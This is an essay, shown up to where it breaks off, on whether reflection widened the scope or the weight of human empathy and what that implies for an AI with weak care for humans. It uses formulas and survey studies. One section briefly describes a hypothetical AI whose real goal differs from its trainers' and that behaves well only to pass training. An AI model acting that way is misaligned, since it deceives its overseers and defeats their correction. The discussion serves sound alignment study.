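# Wider concern or weightier concern: what reflection did to human empathy, and what an AI's weak care for humans would need

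## The argument from the expanding moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or a society counts for their own sake. If the circle includes only the family, an injury to a stranger matters only when it affects the family. In many societies the circle has widened over the past few centuries to include foreigners, people of other races and some animals, and philosophers have credited much of this change to reasoning. Some writers on artificial intelligence draw hope from that history. If reflection made humans kinder, it might make an AI kinder too. An AI whose makers had managed to give it only a little care for humans might even come to care about them a good deal.

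How far the history supports the hope depends on how thinking changed human kindness. People may have come to feel concern for more beings, and they may also have come to let that concern override their own interests more often. These two changes are easy to confuse.

### Sentiment, reflection and the circle

A sentiment is a lasting disposition to feel and act in a certain way toward something. The most relevant sentiment here is compassion toward those who suffer. A compassionate nurse is still compassionate while asleep, because the disposition remains when the feeling is absent. Someone who cries at a film and forgets it by the next morning may have no such disposition. A person can also be strongly disposed to feel compassion but only weakly disposed to act on it.

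Reflection is thinking over one's own values, by argument or by comparing cases, in a way that can change them. Finding an easier way to get something one already wants doesn't count. Someone who is fond of dogs and eats pork, and who notices that the two conflict, has started to reflect. Reflection in this sense doesn't necessarily make people kinder. That person may give up pork, but may also find a reason to treat pigs differently from dogs, or come to care a little less about dogs.

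Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the second century, placed each person at the centre of a series of concentric circles and held that duty is strongest toward the innermost. The historian William Lecky developed the idea more fully in 1869, in *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne*. By 1906 the American writer J. Howard Moore was drawing on Darwin to argue that people whose concern stops at their own species repeat an old tribal mistake on a larger scale. Peter Singer gave the idea its modern form in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In his account, altruism began with family and tribe, spread to nation and race, is now reaching all of humanity and ought to extend to most animals. He argues that reason drives this expansion by generalising impulses that evolution had fitted to a small group. The circle has also contracted in places, since gods, dead ancestors and some animals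 that religion once protected have arguably lost standing in many societies. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that works to expand the circle, distinguishes a circle of attitudes from a circle of actions, because a society can believe that a creature matters and still treat it as before.

### Why an AI might start with weak care

Weak care is a real but very small preference, among an AI's many preferences, for humans to fare well. An AI that treats people decently only because they control its electricity supply does not have weak care, since it would stop treating them decently if they lost that control. An AI with weak care would prefer that humans do well if other things were equal, but they seldom are, and a preference this small may lose to almost anything else the AI wants.

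Present training methods give a fairly concrete reason to expect something of the kind. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing. To predict how a letter of condolence or a quarrel over a will continues, the model has to learn how kind and cruel people talk and behave. The resulting model can imitate more or less the whole human range of kindness, depending on the prompt. Developers then train it further, strengthening the answers that raters judge helpful and harmless, and this seems to push its behaviour toward the kind end of the range. Training for other goals, such as making money or winning against rivals, could push it back. Kind behaviour does not establish that the finished system wants humans to do well, but its preferences form at least partly from human kindness.

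The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a more general case. An intelligent mind probably has messy preferences with many parts. The more parts there are, and the more independent they are, the more likely it is that at least a tiny share of them is kind. Humans, the only available example of smart minds, have messy preferences too, and Christiano thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of weaker agents. He therefore finds it odd to be confident that an AI's kindness will be below one part in a trillion, which is a million times less than a millionth.

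Much of the disagreement about this is over how training might go wrong. If an AI ends up with a distorted copy of what its trainers wanted, some care for humans would probably survive. But training might instead produce a system whose real goal has nothing to do with its trainers' wishes, and which behaves well because that gets it through training. Such a system might not care about humans at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both think that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, lean toward the second possibility. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that AIs could acquire slightly human-like preferences in many ways, but deny that most of those ways lead to a slightly nice future for humans. They point out that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent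 nice, because it can have many different reasons for acting that way.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares responds to what he calls a common intuition, that an AI will care about people at least a tiny bit, enough to leave them alone. He replies that even a tiny bit of care is hard to get if it has to last as the AI grows more capable and reflects. In his reply, reflection is a danger to weak care, whereas in the hopeful argument it would turn a little care into more.

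### The hopeful argument

In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human empathy began weak and narrow.
2. Reflection made it count for more.
3. An AI may start with weak care for humans.
4. The AI's reflection would do to that care what human reflection did to human empathy.

The conclusion is that an AI with weak care for humans would come to care more about them as it reflected, and that nobody would have to build in the stronger care.

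Premises 1 and 2 are claims about human history. Premise 2 requires both that empathy came to count for more and that reflection caused the change, but something else, such as growing wealth, might have caused it. Premise 3 rests on considerations like those about training and messy preferences. Premise 4 is an analogy, and it could fail even if the other three premises were true, because a process that changed human minds in one direction might change a different kind of mind in another direction or not at all.

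A more familiar argument holds that greater intelligence leads to greater goodness. As Dung (2024) presents it in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a smarter person should, other things equal, know more and be better at reasoning and learning, in morality as in other subjects. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century became supporters of Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, defends a related hope in answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a machine far cleverer than humans would have no special reason to share their goals.

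People who have never read any philosophy also make this inference easily. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports that people who see intelligence in an AI tend to infer both moral competence and moral motivation from it. But a system could be excellent at working out what a decent person would do and have no wish to do it. Bostrom (2003) had already distinguished the two in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics so far as ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its original motivations would be up to its designers.

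Premise 3 is meant to close that gap. It gives the AI a small concern for humans from the beginning, so the argument does not need intelligence to produce that concern from nothing, nor does it need moral facts that any sufficiently clever mind would discover and obey. The argument is therefore more modest than the inference from intelligence to goodness, but it depends entirely on what reflection does to a motive that is already there.

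### Sumner's version

The best-known recent claim of this kind comes from the economist Scott Sumner, who taught at Bentley University for more than thirty years and is known mainly for his blog on monetary policy, *The Money Illusion*. At LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers in 2025, he discussed AI with Soares and debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who released the recording that June as Doom Debates' *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?* (2025). The written account of Sumner's claim comes from two posts that the blogger Peter McCluskey wrote in reply to him.

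According to McCluskey's *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), Sumner thinks increasing intelligence has made agents more ethical, and is cautiously optimistic that this pattern will continue once AIs are smarter than humans. McCluskey guesses that Sumner is extrapolating mainly from human trends, and adds that the animal kingdom would show a similar pattern, since even multicellular life began when single cells started to cooperate.

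McCluskey then divides the claim in two. He gives better than a 90 percent chance to the first part, that the world will belong to entities that cooperate, in part because their ethics is at least as advanced as ours. He is only weakly reassured about the second part, that humans will be among those they cooperate with. One reason is that people judge the growth of the moral circle by their current moral standards, so a passing fad looks about as good as a lasting improvement. Economists, by contrast, can track the gains from cooperation with fairly objective figures such as life expectancy.

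The debate with Shapira contained a fuller version, which McCluskey discussed in *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025). McCluskey reads Sumner as following the philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the usual idea of moral truth and held that moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on society and history. Sumner also holds that an unaligned AI, one that has not taken on its makers' values, would probably have better ethics than an aligned one. If Nazis built an AI and failed to align it, it would empathise with Jews more than an AI that shared Nazi values. Present-day culture is probably making moral mistakes too, which a wiser AI could correct. McCluskey thinks this is partly right, but suspects it depends on contradictions within the Nazi moral system. An AI that started from consistent but cruel values would have no contradictions to resolve.

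McCluskey also says Sumner's position implies that psychopaths cannot empathise because something is missing from their cognition. By McCluskey's reading of expert opinion, they can empathise but usually don't unless it serves their goals or someone prompts them to. He cites an answer from an AI search engine, which is weak support for a claim about clinical psychology. If the claim is right, though, psychopaths are a human example of understanding other people's feelings well but giving them little weight.

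Sumner was arguing mainly against highly confident predictions of doom. McCluskey agrees that uncertainty about where moral circles are heading is probably enough to bring a sensible estimate of doom below 90 percent, but says that getting to 50 percent or lower requires looking at which goals developers are likely to train into AIs. Writing for Econlib in March 2017, Sumner himself urged readers to take the threat seriously because the experts were so sharply divided. In his own field, he wrote, a split like that shows that "we simply don't know enough to know who's right", and if the same held for AI he was very worried.

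### What "count for more" can mean

"More ethical" in Sumner's claim and "count for more" in premise 2 are ambiguous in the same way. Either phrase can mean that empathy covers more beings, which is a change in its scope, or that it outweighs self-interest more often when the two conflict, which is a change in its weight. The hopeful argument is valid only if "count for more" keeps the same meaning from premise 2 to the conclusion.

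A man might never think about people in other countries at twenty, but at forty, after travelling, reading and losing some arguments, sincerely pity the victims of a flood on another continent. He now believes that their lives matter as much as his neighbours' lives do. Yet in those twenty years he has never given money to a relief fund, although he could easily have afforded to, or gone without anything for the sake of a distant stranger. His compassion covers hundreds of millions more people than it used to, but it has never outweighed his other concerns when they conflicted. He could instead have changed by caring more about the same few neighbours, enough to give up his weekends to help them.

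A friend who asked a man at twenty, and again at forty, whom he felt sorry for would conclude that he had changed a great deal. The answers would be good evidence that his concern had widened. To find out whether it had grown any stronger relative to his self-interest, the friend would have to look at what he did when helping meant giving something up.

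## Scope, gradient and weight defined and measured

Coming to pity flood victims abroad and starting to give up weekends for the same few neighbours are different changes, but both fit into a single formula for how much an outcome is worth to an agent:

value to the agent = own good + *w* × the sum of *g* × (each other being's good)

The sum runs over every being except the agent. Each being's *g* is how much its good counts relative to the good of the being the agent favours most, which has a *g* of 1. The scope of the agent's concern is the set of beings with a *g* above 0. The gradient is how *g* falls from 1 between the beings the agent favours most and those it cares about least. The weight, *w*, sets how much the good of others counts relative to the agent's own. If *w* is 0, the agent gives up nothing for anyone, and if *w* is 1, it treats a favourite's good the same as its own.

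Such an agent helps whenever *w* × *g* × the other being's gain is larger than its own loss. Suppose Ann's *w* is 0.2, and her *g* is 1 for kin and 0 for strangers. She will accept a loss of up to 20 to bring a relative a gain of 100, but no loss to bring a stranger the same gain. The table shows what happens if strangers enter her circle, if her *w* rises, or both.

| | *w* | *g* for kin | *g* for strangers | Most she pays for a gain of 100 to kin | Most she pays for a gain of 100 to a stranger |
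|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at the start | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Strangers' *g* rises | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| *w* rises instead | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Both rise | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 |

Ann's treatment of strangers does not always show whether her *g* for strangers or her *w* has changed. If the most she will give up for a stranger rises from 10 to 20, she may have stopped favouring kin, so that strangers' *g* is now 1, or her *w* may have doubled to 0.4. Her treatment of kin distinguishes the two. If she has only become more impartial, the most she will give up for a relative is still 20, but if her *w* has doubled, it is 40.

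Widening does lead Ann to make some sacrifices she would not have made before. Once strangers' *g* is 0.5, she will give up 9 of her own to bring a stranger a gain of 100. But *g* cannot go above 1, so with a *w* of 0.2 she will never give up more than 20 to bring anyone a gain of 100, however impartial she becomes.

Her behaviour can also improve without a change in *g* or *w*. Ann won't make a visit worth 100 to her sick cousin if it costs her 30, but she will if a new bus line cuts the cost to 15. The price of concern, meaning what an agent must give up to act on it, has halved, and her cousin may well think Ann has become kinder.

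How much she gives up also depends on her estimate of the other being's gain. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* lists three reasons for having less concern for one being than for another: it may have less capacity for welfare, its welfare may matter less, or it may be less likely to matter at all. Someone who thinks ants feel very little will give up little for an ant because she thinks the ant has little to gain, and her *g* for ants could still be 1. Doubt about whether ants matter at all works more like a lower *g*.

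### Edgeworth's coefficient and the discounting curve

Economists had a version of *w* long before psychologists studied moral circles. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Francis Edgeworth considered two people who bargain with each other and each care somewhat about how the other fares. He supposed that one of them tries to maximise P + λΠ, where P is that person's own utility, Π is the other's, and λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy", normally a fraction. With only one other person involved, there is no gradient, and λ corresponds to *w* multiplied by *g*. Edgeworth thought that people already bargained this way at home and might one day do so in politics. He meant the coefficient to describe people in calm moments and expected it to be lower when they were rushing after their own gratification, so one person's λ could vary from day to day.

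Edgeworth argued that as the two coefficients rise, the range of bargains on which the pair might settle narrows toward the one with the greatest total utility. Suppose that two people have 100 coins to divide, and that each person's enjoyment grows with the square root of the coins they hold. Without any sympathy, each would like all 100. If both have a λ of 0.2, each would most like to keep about 96 and give up the other four, because those four add much more to the enjoyment of a partner who has none, even when that enjoyment counts for only a fifth as much as their own. At 0.6, each would like to keep about 74. At 1, both want to split the coins equally, so they have nothing to bargain over.

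Psychologists have since found a way to estimate both weight and gradient from people's choices. In 2006 Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin asked people to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, and then to choose between various sums for themselves and $75 for the person at a given place on the list. The sum that people would forgo fell along a regular curve, known as the social discounting curve:

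*v* = *V* / (1 + *kN*)

Here *N* is the other person's place on the list, *v* is the most that the chooser will forgo for them, *V* is the value of *v* when *N* is zero, and *k* sets how fast *v* falls as *N* increases. *V* corresponds to the weight and *k* to the gradient. If *V* is $80 and *k* is 0.05, the chooser will forgo about $76 for the closest person, $40 for the twentieth and $13 for the hundredth. Halving *k* raises the figure for the hundredth person to about $23 but hardly changes the figure for the closest. Halving *V* instead halves every figure.

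The curve doesn't match the formula perfectly. It never reaches zero, so it has no point where scope could end. The choices were also hypothetical, and a student may look more generous than they are if they expect a close friend to share the $75. Still, the two numbers can vary independently, which makes the curve useful for comparing unusual groups, such as people who have given a kidney to a stranger.

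### Width and depth

Philosophers have recently complained that the picture of a circle hides the gradient. Ruiz (2026), in *My first paper is out!*, summarises an article in which he separates the circle's width, or which beings count, from its depth, or how much they count. He calls Peter Singer's view a "Moral Cylinder" because it gives comparable interests equal weight, whoever has them. Most people, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan, hold something closer to a "Moral Cone". A cone may include everyone, and so can cover exactly the same beings as the cylinder, but the weight declines from ourselves and our families toward strangers and animals.

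Ruiz points out that societies rarely treated women as having no moral standing at all. Much of women's progress therefore consisted of counting for more within a circle they already belonged to, which in the formula is a rise in *g*. He also thinks that people have sometimes given beings negative weight, which a *g* below 0 would represent, as with plagues of insects and enemy soldiers, whose destruction seemed good.

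Ruiz's depth compares recipients with one another, while the weight *w* measures how much the agent will actually give up for them. The two are easy to confuse because both concern how much someone counts. The agent stands at the centre of the cone, so part of its slope lies between the agent and everyone else, but the agent appears there as one more being in the ranking. Ann, whose *w* is 0.2, might have a brother who ranks kin, strangers and animals exactly as she does but has a *w* of 0.6. Their cones would have the same shape from kin outward, but he would give up three times as much as she would for anyone on them.

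Singer's cylinder includes the agent at the same height as everyone else, so anyone who fully lived by it would have a *w* of 1. But a man can be perfectly impartial among other people without having a *w* of 1, for example if he treats a stranger in Peru exactly as he treats his own cousin and gives neither of them anything.

One definition of an expanding circle doesn't distinguish between these changes. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) hold that a community's circle has expanded if a number of beings that used to get less than full moral consideration now get more of it. A rise in strangers' *g* from 0 to 0.1 meets that definition, and so does a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. A rise in *w* might also meet it, if consideration includes what people are willing to give up. Anthis and Paez don't think that concern really forms a tidy circle. They describe a gradient from malice to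 caring about some beings more than about oneself, which is a *w* above 1 in the formula.

### Belief without sacrifice, and sacrifice without belief

*The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, an essay for people who want to widen the circle, contains two cases that are somewhat hard to describe in these terms. Mary thinks that animals' interests matter, but she still eats meat, because giving it up seems like too much effort or because she thinks other good causes deserve her effort more. John thinks that animals' interests don't matter at all, but he is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people, and he urges others to become vegan too. Animals are in Mary's moral circle but not John's if a circle consists of beliefs, and the reverse is true if it consists of behaviour.

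In the formula, John has a *g* of 0 for animals. He gives up meat for the sake of people, which is evidence that his concern for people has some weight. If he learned that cruelty to animals had no effect on how people treat each other, he would have no reason left to be a vegan. Counting vegans to measure concern for animals would therefore wrongly include John.

Mary's two reasons involve different comparisons. If giving up meat is too much effort, then *w* × *g* × the animals' gain is smaller than what meat is worth to her, and she is putting herself first. If she would rather spend the effort on malaria, she is comparing recipients with one another, and her *w* could be quite high. A friend could tell which reason applies by watching whether she does anything about malaria.

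The essay has names for these ways of valuing a being without acting on it. A moral gap is a failure to do what one thinks one ought to do. In a partial competition of interests, people think they owe more to themselves or to those close to them. In an impartial competition, they think something else matters more from anyone's point of view. A moral gap is awkward for the formula because the person seems to have two weights, one they endorse and a smaller one they act on. An argument might raise the endorsed weight without changing the smaller one, which is the one that matters to the flood victims when the man pities them and gives nothing.

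The same essay suggests that cheap cultured meat, grown from cells and indistinguishable from ordinary meat, would leave fewer people's interests in conflict with those of animals. Mary could then stop eating slaughtered animals while giving up almost nothing, so we could infer very little about her *w* from her change of diet. A third character, Susan, also cares about animals, but she supports factory farming because she believes that existing is always better than not existing. Her scope is as wide as Mary's, but she has an odd view of what is good for animals.

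Many people seem to be like Mary. Anthis and Paez report that about 87 percent of American adults believe farmed animals have roughly the same ability as humans to feel pain and discomfort. About 99 percent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at around 5 or 6 percent since 1999. Someone can believe that a pig feels pain without believing that its pain matters, so not all of those 87 percent have pigs within their scope. But even if only a third of them do, most of that third eat meat.

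### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

Psychologists often measure a person's moral circle with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Crimston, Bain and colleagues introduced it in *Moral expansiveness* (2016) because earlier questionnaires had mostly asked people to mark beings as inside or outside the circle. The scale lists thirty entities, three from each of ten groups such as family and friends, stigmatised people, villains, plants and intelligent animals. Respondents place each entity in the inner circle of concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the boundary (0), so totals range from 0 to 90.

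In the first study, 117 Americans averaged 44 points. They put family and friends at the top with hardly any disagreement, followed by members of their own groups, revered people, stigmatised people and outsiders. Intelligent animals came next, ahead of natural environments, simpler animals and plants, and villains came last. The average is not very stable across samples. A second group of 119, recruited through the same website, averaged 54 points, and a third group of 289 averaged 45.

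Crimston and colleagues call the range of beings a person includes "breadth" and the level of concern for each of them "depth". These correspond roughly to scope and gradient, and the total score combines them. Someone who puts ten entities in the inner circle and leaves out the other twenty gets 30 points, the same as someone who puts all thirty on the fringes.

The researchers also wanted the scale to reflect what people would give up, and argued that granting a being moral standing means more when it comes with a commitment to defend it. They therefore described the inner circle as containing beings whose welfare the respondent is obliged to ensure and for whose treatment the respondent is personally responsible. The score therefore partly reflects weight, but that part can't be separated out. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* makes the related criticism that a single answer has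 to cover how much concern a being deserves, how strong one's obligation is and how responsible one feels. At the start of her story, Ann would put family and friends in the inner circle, leave everything else outside and score 9, and she would probably still score 9 after her *w* tripled to 0.6.

To test whether the scale was related to sacrifice, Crimston and colleagues asked people in the second study to imagine an organ shortage at a local hospital. They rated how likely they would be to give a kidney to each of seven people, including a charity worker, a refugee and a convicted murderer. They also rated how likely they would be to donate part of an inheritance to causes such as chimpanzee habitats, and chose between national and wider goals, such as having the best hospitals in America or sending medicines to people abroad who cannot afford them. People with higher scores on the scale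 were more willing to help on all of these measures. The scale improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for several established measures of moral values and moral identity.

In the third study, respondents imagined a dictator who was about to wipe out a group unless one volunteer agreed to die painlessly in its place. They said how much of the group would have to be at risk before they would volunteer. The lowest answer was one to ten members, and the highest was a refusal to volunteer at all. The eight groups included people from the respondent's home town, people from Africa, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and coral reefs. Respondents who scored higher on the scale were more willing to die for each group, though the link was marginal for one. With seventeen other predictors in the analysis, a respondent one standard deviation higher on the scale was 0.16 standard deviations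 higher in overall willingness. In the last of the six studies, the scale also predicted giving time as a volunteer.

The kidney results don't show that people with wider circles give their concern more weight, because the formula predicts these results even if everyone has the same *w*. A person who gives refugees a *g* of 0.8 will do more for them than a person who gives them 0.1. In the home-town result, people with wide circles were apparently somewhat readier to die for their neighbours too. Neighbours are probably well inside nearly everyone's circle already, so this difference could reflect a higher *w*. But it is a small difference in what people say they would do about an imaginary dictator, and some people may just give generous answers to every question. The study also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show what happens to a person's weight when their circle grows.

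### Does a wider circle add to concern or divide it?

The formula treats concern as per-head, so each being added to the circle adds a term to the sum and increases the total claim on the agent. Concern could also be pooled, with a fixed total, so that each added being leaves less for the others.

Suppose Ann has ten relatives, and a change in the law would gain each of them 100. She would pay up to 20 for each relative's gain, so the law is worth 200 to her. Thirty strangers, who would also gain 100 each, now enter her circle with a *g* of 0.5. If her concern is per-head, the law is now worth 500 to her, 200 for her relatives and 300 for the strangers. If her concern is pooled, the law is still worth only 200, spread over all forty people. The most she will pay for one relative's gain then drops from 20 to 8, and the most she will pay for a stranger's is 4.

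Neither version seems right for someone who sincerely cares about everyone on Earth. If Ann's concern were per-head, she would give up everything she owns for a law that brought each of eight billion strangers a trivial benefit. She would have almost no concern left for her own children if it were pooled. Most people are presumably somewhere in between. Where a mind falls would matter to anyone who depended on its concern, including humans under a weakly caring AI, because the more its concern is pooled, the less remains for those already in its circle when others are added.

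The best-known data come from a task designed on the assumption of pooling. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" each, to treat as a currency they could spend on others. Participants divided the units among sixteen categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. The categories did not overlap, so units for "all people in your country" did not also go to relatives. More conservative participants gave more units to humans as against animals, plants and the rest, with a correlation of 0.32.

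Waytz and colleagues recognized that a fixed budget forces anyone who gives more to mammals to give less to others, however they really feel. They therefore ran the task again with 263 people who could hand out as many units as they liked. More conservative participants still tended to give a larger share of their units to humans, but the correlation was weaker, at 0.14. The total number of units was unrelated to politics, and the researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives have about the same amount of moral regard but distribute it differently.

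That conclusion depends on a unit meaning the same thing to different participants, and it isn't clear that it did. Participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, but neither the person who awarded 10 units nor the person who awarded 10⁵³ gave up anything, because neither version of the task let people keep units for themselves. The shares may tell us something about scope and gradient, but no total, fixed or free, could measure *w*.

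Waytz and colleagues also asked participants to click on the ring that best showed how far their moral circle extended, and published the clicks as two heatmaps, one for liberals and one for conservatives. The liberals' clicks were further out. The heatmaps later became a meme. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) recounts that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families. But a click marked the outer limit of a person's concern, not where it was strongest, so the commentators mistook a map of scope for a map of the gradient.

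Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. They analysed Moral Expansiveness Scale ratings from a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans and from 3,201 people in four online samples, then ran a preregistered study with another 899 people. The scale rates each entity separately, so people can rate one highly without rating another lower. People who rated distant beings highly did not rate close ones lower. *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, an earlier version of the work covering the first two datasets, reported a positive correlation between concern for close and distant beings. Both liberals and conservatives rated the people closest to them highest.

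The 899 people in the new study also had to divide 100 points among the same categories, so giving more to one meant giving less to others. Liberals gave more points than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly fewer to family and friends, although family and friends still came first for everyone. The political differences were modest throughout. Law told Dolan that they often accounted for only one to three percent of the variation in concern for distant beings.

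The same people's concern looked per-head when they gave free ratings and pooled when they divided a budget. Neither result is very surprising. Nearly everyone gives family the highest rating on a four-point scale, which leaves little room to see whether a wide circle dilutes concern at the centre, and people who tend to give high ratings will produce a positive correlation whatever they feel. When people divide 100 points, giving more to one group necessarily leaves less for the others. Law and colleagues want to repeat the work with choices that require people to give something up. If participants could keep the money they did not give away, and the number of recipients varied, the results would bear on both weight and pooling.

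The economist Benjamin Enke and his co-authors have a cleaner way to measure the gradient alone. They ask people to split a hypothetical sum between a stranger and a member of one of their own groups, such as a neighbour or a relative. They call a person who splits the money evenly a universalist. The respondent cannot keep any of the money, so a selfish person and a generous one may give the same answer. In the formula, *w* multiplies the cousin's good and the stranger's good alike, so tripling it does not change the best split. Measuring overall altruism requires a different question, in which the respondent's own money is at stake.

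Enke and his co-authors also asked Americans about their donations. The universalists reported giving more to global causes than other people did, and less to local ones. Pooled concern would produce roughly this pattern, because it would move giving outward without necessarily increasing the total. But the same pattern would be expected from people with limited money to give, and the donations were self-reported.

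### Concern and the number of victims

People's concern seems to grow very little with the number of victims, which is perhaps the best evidence that it is not a sum of equal concern for each one. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups of people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If every bird had counted equally, the third group would have offered about a hundred times as much as the first. It offered only a tenth more, or about one ninetieth as much per bird.

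The birds were within people's scope in every version of the survey, so it concerns how many beings an agent can help, which is slightly different from how many it cares about. The answers may also reflect how much respondents were moved to pay by picturing a single oil-soaked bird, or what they thought was a decent contribution to a good cause. No respondent saw all three numbers and had to justify paying almost the same for each.

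Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found something similar with sick children. People who read about one child with a name and a photograph gave more toward treatment than people who read about a group of eight. But when people saw both appeals and could choose between them, they tended to choose the group. Comparing the appeals led people to consider the number of children, at least when choosing whom to help, but it did not by itself lead them to give up more.

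Self-interest may partly explain why large numbers of victims move people so little. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne reported in 2011 that people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one when they expected to be asked for money, but not when they expected no request. Their explanation was that people foresee how expensive it would be to feel for all eight, so they suppress the feeling. If that is right, some of what looks like pooled concern is concern with a low weight, which weakens when helping would cost a lot.

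## How reasoning from consistency widens scope

People sometimes come to care about beings they used to ignore because someone has argued them into it. The argument usually starts from a being they already care about. For a woman who loves her dog and eats pork, it might go like this:

1. She would be horrified to see someone kick her dog.
2. She asks herself what would be bad about the kick, and answers that it would hurt the dog.
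3. She learns that a kick hurts a pig in much the same way.
4. She looks for a difference between the two animals that would justify ignoring the pig's pain.
5. If she can't find one, she begins to care what happens to pigs.

Most of the arguing happens at step 4. She may say that the dog is hers and the pig isn't. But she would also object if someone kicked a stray, so ownership can't be what makes the kick bad. She may say that dogs are cleverer, but then she has to find out whether that's true and whether she would mind the kick less if the dog were stupid.

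Her answer at step 2 determines how far her concern can spread. If she cares about the dog because it can feel pain, her concern extends to pigs and perhaps to fish, but if she cares because it is loyal, her concern would hardly extend beyond dogs. If she loves this one dog for no quality that another animal could share, the reasoning cannot start. The same steps can also narrow concern, as when people decide that a spirit they used to honour does not exist. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern accuses believers in an expanding circle of ignoring this kind of exclusion.

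Singer (1997), in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, takes his students through similar steps. They agree that they ought to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it muddies their clothes. He then asks whether it would matter if the child were in another country but just as easy to save, and nearly all of them say no. He concludes that the overwhelming majority have reached at least the second-to-last stage of Lecky's expanding circle. He adds that many of them don't act as they acknowledge they ought to.

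### Reasons that do not stop at the group

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) tries to explain why people reason like this. He starts with a small group whose members can talk. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without having to justify the difference. But if a woman takes nuts that others have gathered and won't let anyone take hers, the others can ask her why the two cases differ. "Because it benefits me" won't persuade them. She needs a reason they could accept too, such as that great warriors deserve more nuts. She may say this only because she is a great warrior, but the reason also covers anyone who fights as well as she does, and it will stop covering her when her skill fades.

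Within the group, then, she cannot claim more for her relatives than she allows others to claim for theirs. Singer next asks why her society's interests should count for more than another society's. If her only answer is that it is her society, she is relying on the kind of reason she has already rejected among her neighbours. Singer thinks that, to the extent that people reason, they cannot keep rejecting this kind of reason within their society while accepting it between societies. He compares reasoning to an escalator that people may board intending to go only a few metres and then find hard to leave before the top. Followed to its end, the reasoning extends concern to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. It stops there because when we imagine being a tree under the axe, we find "a perfect blank". Singer also holds that the agent's own interests count no more than the similar interests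 of others, which is a bolder claim than that strangers count as much as kin.

A patriot can reason consistently and still stop widening her concern earlier than Singer allows. She can say that everyone, Peruvians included, ought to put their own society first. Her rule is general, and it has the same form as the special duties to family that Singer himself finds in ethical systems everywhere.

Singer asks what supports rules of this kind. If the patriot's rule makes everyone better off, its basis is equal concern for everyone. If she simply likes it, her liking is one preference to weigh among many. If she says it is true whatever anyone prefers, she must explain what such a truth is and how she knows it. But she can ask Singer the same questions about equal concern. He answers that his principle requires only that we have interests and can see them from a broader point of view. Someone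 can see that her society is one among many, however, and still not know how much the others should count. Singer seems to need a further premise, and in the preface to the 2011 edition he wrote that he had become more open to objective truth in ethics.

The patriot could defend her duty to fellow citizens by saying that it feels obvious. Singer's essay *Outsiders* answers with another comparison of like cases. Thinkers in many times and places found special duties to their own race or religion just as obvious, and contemporary ethicists do not accept that feeling as grounds for those duties.

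### Hume's general point of view

David Hume had described a different way of correcting partiality in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He thought that moral approval comes from sympathy, by which he meant that people catch one another's feelings. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he raised an objection to his own theory. We sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners, yet we approve of the same good qualities equally in China and in England.

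His solution was that we correct for where we stand. If each of us judged people only from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another, and we would contradict ourselves whenever we moved. We adopt "steady and general points of view" so that we can talk to one another at all. Similarly, a face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but we don't call it less beautiful. A man may feel more affection for a diligent servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without thinking the servant more admirable.

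Hume doubted that this correction changes our feelings much. He wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language where the sentiments are too stubborn. He thought that people seldom heartily love what is far away and brings them no benefit, and that "our passions do not readily follow the determination of our judgment".

A person's concern can therefore fall off with distance much more steeply when she acts than when she judges. Hume's general point of view is also mainly for judging character. To judge a man in China, we sympathise with the people around him, and we may conclude that he is an excellent father while we care very little about his children. Singer's students could all have judged the case of the distant child in the same way, while caring very little about the child.

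### Consistency sets no level

Suppose Ann starts out caring only about her relatives, then decides that strangers are not relevantly different, and her feelings follow her judgement. She now has to count relatives and strangers alike. The table shows some ways she could do that. The last column gives the most she would pay for the law described earlier, which brings a gain of 100 to each of ten relatives and thirty strangers.

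| | A relative's good counts for | A stranger's good counts for | Most she pays for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at the start | 0.2 | 0 | 200 |
| Strangers rise to the level of kin | 0.2 | 0.2 | 800 |
| They meet halfway | 0.1 | 0.1 | 400 |
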